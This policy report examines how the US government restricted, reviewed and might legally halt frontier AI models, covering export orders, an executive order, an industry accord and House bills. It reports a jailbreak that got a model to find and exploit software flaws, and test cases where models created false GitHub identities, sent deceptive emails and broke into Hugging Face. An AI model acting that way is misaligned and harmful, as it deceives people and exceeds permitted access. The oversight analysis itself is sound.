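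The bureau's past advice supports the same conclusion. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on to conclude that remote use of cloud software is not an export. All three were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers that already exist.

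The department could reply that a user can extract the model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. But the *Harvard Law Review* essay points to a similar problem in ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code it can run. A skilled person can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It's hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more than the possibility of recovering source code.

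The department has a better argument based on the model's answers. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gave a person abroad such information, Anthropic would have released it in the ordinary sense, by sending it in writing. The department would not have to prove that the user had obtained any part of the model. This argument also fits the danger better than one about weights, because an attacker mainly needs the model's help and has no use for a copy of it.

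The argument applies to only some of Fable 5's answers. A student in Paris who asks it to summarise a novel receives nothing that export law controls. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. In his letter, Lutnick did not identify any dangerous outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. Under the rules in force in June, the case against the department is stronger.

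Whether remote use counts as an export also matters to companies that have never trained a frontier model. Mayer Brown warns that if it does, many businesses that sell AI services online to foreign customers could need licences, as could those whose foreign employees maintain the systems.

The president's emergency powers would not clearly have given the government a firmer legal basis. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act protects "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably qualify. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says the export regulations lack this protection. However, the commerce secretary cannot use Section 4817 against technology described in the act's provision on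 informational materials, so a challenger could try the same argument against Lutnick's letter.

### What the safeguard failure showed

Despite Fable 5's safeguards, Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

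Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If that is right, taking Fable 5 offline did not deprive attackers of any ability the report had demonstrated. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but a cybersecurity researcher quoted by R Street, who reviewed the findings, also thought Amazon's team had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

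The comparison does not fully resolve the government's worry, because it covers only what one jailbreak obtained, and a better one might have obtained more. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep the public from those abilities. An official who learned that one safeguard had failed could reasonably ask how many others would. Anthropic answered that Fable 5 had several layers of protection, and that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that opened up a wide range of dangerous abilities.

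During the shutdown Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the new safeguards and the ones in place when Lutnick sent his letter and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

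### Voice: who took part

In one respect, the order gave people more of a voice than Anthropic's choice of partners for Glasswing did, because Lutnick serves an elected president and used a law passed by Congress. But the public had no chance to comment before the letter was issued, and the foreign users it targeted do not vote in American elections.

After the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had to ask for an explanation. On 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same ability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem before the order. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the order and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June.

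In July, members of the House were still asking about the basis for the order. Kessler told them it was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call, and would not say whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

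### Procedure: notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic had almost no notice of the order, which took effect immediately on a Friday evening. Sacks maintains that the administration had asked the company to act before issuing the order, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had contacted it that same Friday, so any warning may have come only hours earlier. The government had not published a standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before it would withdraw a model. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government and reportedly received approval, so it had little reason to expect the order.

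The legal reason Lutnick gave was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models. He did not give the facts behind it, so Anthropic had to guess which jailbreak he meant. The public could not read this reason until journalists obtained the letter several days later.

The lack of reasons was especially damaging because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before given an American company. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in June.

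Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, since Amazon's report would be enough to explain the officials' alarm. But without published evidence, outsiders could not tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment, so even a well-founded order would have looked suspicious.

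Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the department that had imposed the order would decide the application. The company had little more recourse in the courts, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal rules on public rulemaking and the usual route to judicial review. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, concluded that licensing decisions under that law were final and that courts could not review them.

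Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control law, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. The legal questions were therefore left unresolved, and the Commerce Department could send another developer the same kind of letter.

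The second letter did not make the procedure much more predictable. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), so an organisation that regained Mythos 5 in June could not be sure of keeping it through July.

### Result: what the order changed

The order led to a better safeguard against one jailbreak, but hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. R Street argued that the episode also gave other countries a reason to build their own models, because it showed that Washington could cut off American ones without explanation.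 It is unknown whether the shutdown prevented an attack, but Anthropic reported no harmful use of the jailbreak.

The promises Anthropic made when the controls ended may outlast the shutdown's other effects. The company will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and give them its threat reports before publishing them. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry.

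Some of Anthropic's promises continued nearly two years of cooperation, so the order wasn't the only reason for them. But Anthropic made them just after the government had shown that it could shut down the company's best models overnight. Kessler told the House committee that other developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick, in announcing the end of the controls, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. No published rule had required that approval when the model launched.

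Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would be based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale could have helped in June, when the two sides used the same word for very different dangers. However, the companies drafting it are among those that would be judged by it, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was not in the initial group.

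### The case for acting within hours

A government sometimes needs to act faster than public rulemaking allows. Attackers can use a dangerous jailbreak the same day it is shared online, while a public comment period usually takes weeks or months. The developer can act quickly but may hesitate for financial reasons. Withdrawing its newest product was costly for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier and which investors had valued at more than $900 billion. Officials may also have good reason to keep the details secret for a time, because a full explanation could teach others to repeat the attack.

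A mistaken suspension of a closed model is also easier to reverse than the harm from acting too late. The developer can switch the model back on, although customers will have lost time and money. If the government instead waits for certainty and attackers disable a hospital's computers, it cannot undo the harm to patients.

Many of the order's critics accept that governments need some power of this kind. Anthropic wrote on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law. *On Fable and Export Controls*, by AI Village, a group that helped draft the security experts' letter, agrees that states have a right to regulate their companies. Days before Lutnick wrote to him, Dario Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

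The need for speed explains how officials acted on the first evening much better than how they acted over the next two weeks. They could have shown Anthropic the evidence in confidence that night and told it what fix would end the order. They could have restored access for known users of Mythos 5 within a day or two. Mayer Brown also suggests that the department could publish the technical features that worry it, so other developers could tell whether their own models raise the same concerns.

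Export law was a poor tool even for an urgent problem. It restricts access by nationality, so the order covered Legion's staff in Canada but not an American criminal. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A power designed for AI emergencies could require a developer to disable the dangerous function for everyone and leave the rest of the model running. Orders under it could also expire after a few days unless officials justified them to someone outside the department, such as a judge. Lutnick's order had no expiry date, and neither Anthropic nor its customers knew what would end it.

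## The White House's voluntary review of new models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites but does not require developers to show the government their most capable models before release. By the end of that month, OpenAI had postponed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. In September, leaders of six technology companies signed a further set of voluntary promises. Much of this depends on informal pressure, in which officials make a request and a company considers what might happen if it refuses.

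### What the order provides

The government already tested some models before release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports later agreements with three more developers. The new order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a longer process.

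1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
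4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, not to the public. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect a narrower release to those partners to follow the government's review. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

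Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the White House chose the NSA, an intelligence agency, over a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks but does most of its work in secret. The order provides no appeal for a developer that disagrees with the NSA's director. Like many executive orders, it also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

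The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one with the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, would not qualify unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Lutnick could therefore take Fable 5 offline without breaching the order.

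### The draft that Trump declined to sign

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing. He told reporters that he disliked parts of it and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays a Politico report that David Sacks had spoken to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that developers were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged Trump to sign.

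The May draft and the signed order are almost identical on the review of models, although Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, describes the draft as broader. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30. Both texts contain the classified benchmark, the NSA director's role, the joint choice of partners and the clause against licensing.

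Developers therefore gained up to two months per model, but Sacks's worry that voluntary review could become compulsory applies equally to the order Trump signed. The shorter period also has a drawback, since the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a review may be too short to identify a model's risks.

### An unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to turn this outline into a working framework. They finished on time but declined to publish it. The order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework, and a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

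On 4 August officials showed the document to a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies that saw it have had to rely partly on memory.

The public knows about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meeting. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One source described the government's approach to the definition as telling companies "you know what I mean". Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. During it, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

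The developer's own employees would have limited access during that period. Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this could restrict internal use, which earlier proposals for governing AI often ignored. A company that relies on its newest model to write code could lose some of that help for a month.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which lets testers see something close to what customers will use. But by then the developer has probably planned a launch, so any change officials want will be expensive.

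The framework leaves out open-weight models, including the advanced Chinese ones that worry Washington. A Chinese developer would have little reason to volunteer anyway. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the arrangement relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces". According to Nolan, some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A day after the meeting, the Daily Signal reported that the administration was considering adding open models.

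There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could "game" benchmarks to avoid regulation. Laboratories have a harder time preparing a model for a test that nobody outside government has seen. This reasoning does not apply to the rest of the framework, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing how long a review lasts or how a developer can dispute its result. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the document "baffling".

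### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

The government influenced a major launch before the framework existed. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get the model at first, a change Sam Altman called "bad news" in a post.

OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' names with the government (The National, 2026), which could mean only that officials received a list. But Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by Hiru News. If so, officials could have kept the model from a business that OpenAI was willing to supply.

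OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press article published by WCCB Charlotte. The company argued that the restriction kept its best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer systems, but it accepted the delay as the surest way to a wider launch within weeks.

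On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, 13 days after the limited preview began. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this formalised a practice of government approval for public releases.

CNBC reported on 17 July that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval through a new cybersecurity programme, Gold Eagle. Other outlets summarised the report differently. Quartz (2026) described a central government body with authority to decide which partners get new models. According to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*, future releases "could" require approval for each partner, which leaves open whether the rule was already in force. CNBC relied on unnamed sources, and neither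 the administration nor the developers have published a list of approved or rejected customers.

The White House replied that participation was voluntary and denied that it approved AI releases, Constantin reported. Choosing a model's first customers is a separate decision from approving its public release, so officials could do the first and still accurately deny the second. The denial is harder to reconcile with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI delayed that model's public launch at the government's request and went ahead a day after the reported green light.

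If CNBC's sources are right, officials also went beyond the order, which describes developers and the government selecting partners together. The order creates a clearinghouse led by the Treasury, but its job is to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

The case for involving the government in choosing who gets access is still reasonable. Anthropic left CISA out of its first group of Mythos Preview users. The June order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, and developers have little commercial reason to put those customers first. But officials can have favourites too, and a hospital that is refused access can't argue its case without knowing the criteria.

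### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed an accord at the White House with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft, which had attended the August meeting, did not sign.

The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* says there are four steps. The fourth is presumably an internal audit team, since the board committee has to consider reports from both internal and external auditors.

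Trump acknowledged that the accord has no legal force by calling it "morally binding". None of the reported steps would let an auditor stop a release or require a company to publish the auditor's findings. The company hires the auditor, and a committee of the company's own board reads the report. Some signatories were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

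In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading developers to make an earlier set of voluntary commitments, including safety testing. Some companies reported progress on them. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would still keep them. Only some explicitly said yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and nobody could compel the others to answer.

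The accord became more specific on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce a process for internal controls by then, including checks that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, because each company "will aim to" have one meet by that date, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

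Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably apply. The standards are also internal, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets them even if they are too low. Still, the dates let outsiders check whether a company has kept its promise to the president, because a company with no auditor in January will have broken it.

### When a request becomes compulsory

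Participation is voluntary if a company that declines loses only the benefits of taking part, but compulsory in practice if the company also risks losing something it already had, such as the freedom to sell its product. For example, a bar owner can refuse when the police ask her to close early on the night of a football match, but she has to think harder about refusing if the same officers will advise on renewing her licence.

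Most of the incentives in the June order pass this test. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that participating companies may help shape the network of trusted partners and gain credibility with national security agencies. Levi and colleagues note that the order does not penalize companies for staying out, but warn that those companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts. Contracts are a borderline case because a government may choose its own suppliers, but a developer that already depends on federal work could find the loss hard to bear.

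The threat of export controls clearly fails the test. Kessler, the head of BIS, warned in July that his bureau could act against developers that ignored the voluntary process. The process has no penalties of its own, but export controls had just removed a rival's best models from the market.

The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's experience in mind when it limited GPT-5.6. The request did come within two weeks of Lutnick's first letter, but OpenAI has not said that it feared a similar order. It may also have thought the request reasonable for a model with strong cyber abilities. In mid-June the White House said it had no plan to extend the controls to other developers, Digital Today reported. An official attributed the action against Anthropic to the company's refusal to fix vulnerabilities. Other companies could take that as reassurance or as advice to do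 what officials ask.

Critics who want very different policies have reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of R Street called the administration's approach a "de facto licensing regime" made in private, and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. A formal licensing system at least gives a company published criteria and a decision it can challenge. OpenAI instead received a request and agreed to it, so a court has nothing to review.

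The strongest argument for the voluntary review is speed. Officials produced a framework within 60 days. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described Congress at the time as "frozen" on AI as the midterm elections approached. Officials can also revise the framework without waiting for a vote, whereas a law that listed dangerous abilities in detail could be out of date before the first company had to comply. OpenAI found that its own safety framework had aged badly in three years.

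That flexibility creates some difficulty for the companies. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Officials could publish each version of the framework without losing much speed, as software companies do when they change their terms of service. They could also commit to giving written reasons whenever they ask a company to delay a launch. Neither step would need an act of Congress.

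### Can officials judge the models?

Developers know how they trained a model and where earlier versions failed. Officials start without this knowledge and have at most 30 days for their review. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which agencies would do the technical work of building a benchmark, or what resources they would have, since the order provides no new money. The White House has asked Congress to make sure agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, according to Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*.

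A tester can measure what a model does without knowing how it works inside. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra and found a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. The NSA may also know about attackers' methods and weak points in government networks that no developer has seen. Officials can ask the developer about the rest, including the training data and the developer's own attempts to break the model. But the more officials learn, the more attractive their files become to foreign spies, a risk that the Congressional Research Service also raises.

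Testing models also carries risks. The British institute disclosed that in July two models it was evaluating took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety filters. Nolan reports that its researchers still do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. The high-security environments in the American framework should make this less likely, though a model cut off from the internet may behave differently from one in ordinary use.

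Even with a perfect measurement, officials deciding whether to delay a model would have to weigh the harm an attacker might do with it against the benefit of letting hospitals and banks use it to repair flaws sooner. Neither developers nor intelligence officers have special expertise in that choice. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, argues that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

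## Bills in Congress that would let the government stop a model

The Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 offline under an export law, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to. Congress has never passed a law on when the government may stop an AI model. Three bills in the House of Representatives and a draft that Anthropic has circulated would specify when it may.

### The four proposals

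The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the broadest of the bills, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill in the US House of Representatives. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents.

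Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, followed with the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would require developers to submit powerful models to the NSA before release, according to MeriTalk. Under the president's June order, showing a model to officials is voluntary.

Anthropic's draft bill became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been pitching it to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

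| | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later training | Those with computing costs above $100 million, from a company that sells access and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year | Powerful general-purpose models, under rules the Commerce Department would write | Frontier models; no size threshold reported |
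| **Who may stop one** | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally carry out before release | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **Harm threshold** | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | An incident that has already happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, loss of control or resistance to shutdown | Abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons; no figure reported | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
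| **Standard of proof** | "Adequate evidence", which the secretary must show at a hearing | None stated; the secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | None reported | None reported |
| **Court review** | Federal district court in Washington, once the order is final | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company petitions within 60 days | None reported | The judge decides before any halt |
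| **If the government misses its deadline** | The order lapses | The company's appeal to the department fails and the order stands | The developer may release the model | None reported |

### How a halt would work under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed procedure of the four.

1. The commerce secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
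2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and must show the developer all the information behind the order.
3. The secretary may then issue a final order, with facts and reasons in writing. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after examining the facts again.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in court, where a judge may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

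A provisional order would last at most 45 days. If the developer requested a hearing and the secretary never ruled on it, the secretary could not issue a final order. The provisional order would then lapse, and the secretary could not issue another based on the same facts. Homeland Security would have less reason to hurry under the Kill Switch Act. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request would automatically fail if the department did not answer within five days.

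This procedure would have corrected much of what went wrong in June. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger to Anthropic, name any fix that would end the order and send Congress a copy within three days. He could also have limited the order to particular users or functions. But courts generally could not review a provisional order, so a shutdown as short as the 18-day export controls on Fable 5 could end before a judge had any power to examine it. The public might not see the order either, because the secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional ones.

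The FRONTIER Act would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from stopping a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future secretary might still try an export order by giving a different reason, as Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence. The developer could reply that the ban applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason.

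An order would cover both modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would not bind outsiders who had already downloaded open weights, unless they knew of the order and were working with the developer to evade it.

### A model that could cause a $300 million cyberattack

Suppose an independent evaluator tests a model two weeks before its launch and concludes that it could carry out a cyberattack costing $300 million, with no deaths or serious injuries.

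The commerce secretary could not stop the launch under the FRONTIER Act, because the damage is well below $1 billion. The evaluator would not have to refer the model to the secretary either. Officials would have more freedom under older laws. The bill's ban on using other legal routes applies only to catastrophic risks, so the Commerce Department could still try an export order against this smaller danger, without the bill's hearings and time limits.

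Anthropic's draft has the same damage threshold, so the department would have no case to take to a judge.

Homeland Security could not act either, even though $300 million is three times the damage threshold in the Kill Switch Act. The department may issue an order only after an incident "has occurred" outside testing, and an evaluator's warning is not an incident. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a broader power than the bill grants, one over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

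If the company released the model and the attack then happened, the department could order a shutdown, but only if the model had acted in a way its developer or operator did not intend. Even then, the department might not have this power over a new model, because the company must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means one particular model, a model released in March would have no revenue from the year before. If it means the company's AI systems in general, the largest developers would easily meet the threshold. The department could issue a rule defining the phrase.

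Only the American AI Security Act would probably stop the launch. The developer would have to give the NSA information about its safety tests, so the agency would probably learn of the evaluator's finding. The NSA could then recommend a fix, such as a stronger filter on hacking requests, and the developer generally could not release the model until it had made the change. But if the NSA did not finish its review within 30 days, or 60 with an extension, the developer could release the model anyway.

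An estimate of $1.2 billion would change two of the four results. The commerce secretary could issue an order under the FRONTIER Act, and a judge could halt the model under Anthropic's draft. In both cases the evaluator would have to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The risk would also have to be imminent, which the FRONTIER Act defines as "present or impending". Read literally, this definition requires only the risk to be close, not the attack, so a planned launch might be enough. Homeland Security would still have to wait for an incident.

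The evaluator's estimate therefore matters, and it is bound to be rough. A test can show that a model breaks into a practice network, but the cost of a real attack depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and how quickly the victims recover. Two competent evaluators could see the same test result and estimate costs of $300 million and $1.2 billion.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft bill would not let the government block a model likely to kill only a few people. The draft does not cover fraud either, because it is limited to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. The FRONTIER Act does cover large-scale theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight.

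A high threshold makes it less likely that people will lose a model they depend on, and makes it harder for officials to use a minor fault as a pretext against a company they dislike. But Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the draft mirrors California's SB 53, a law that mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Figures chosen to define the dangers a company must plan for may not be right for deciding when the government can step in.

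### Licensing drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

None of the four proposals would create a full licensing system. The American AI Security Act comes closest, but it would let a company go ahead if officials were late, whereas a licence would make the company wait. An earlier Senate bill went further. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them.

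People who favour licensing often compare AI with medicines. In the United States, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective, mainly through trials on patients, before selling it. The comparison works well for the burden of proof, because the company has the data and the money to collect more. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would also weigh risk as a drug regulator does, judging whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it.

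A frontier model differs from a drug, which is a fixed substance that a company tests against a particular disease. The model has no single use, and customers may connect it to new tools a week after approval. Some users will also try hard to make it misbehave.

An AI regulator could combine approval with later checks, as aviation regulators do. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design, the manufacturer's production system and each finished aircraft. It can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. The agency had certified the MAX partly by delegating work to Boeing's own employees, who knew the aircraft best. An AI regulator with too few experts would be tempted to delegate work to AI companies' employees. It would also lack the kind of science that lets engineers calculate the load at which a wing will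 break, because nobody can calculate when a model will ignore its instructions.

Nuclear licensing is the nearest parallel to requiring a licence both to train a model and to release it. An American power company traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. Such strict control is appropriate because an accident could also harm neighbours who don't use the plant's electricity. However, a reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. Inspectors can also track reactors and their fuel much more easily than model weights, which a thief could copy onto a disk.

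The history of nuclear power is also relevant to which department should be able to stop a model. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in the 1970s because they conflicted. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both rely on the Commerce Department, whose usual work includes promoting American business.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

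A licence normally applies to a product, but some of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how well it protects model weights from theft and how it lets staff use unreleased models. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An examiner who reviews only finished models would have had no reason to inspect that test. An examiner who watches the company all year is more likely to notice such a problem.

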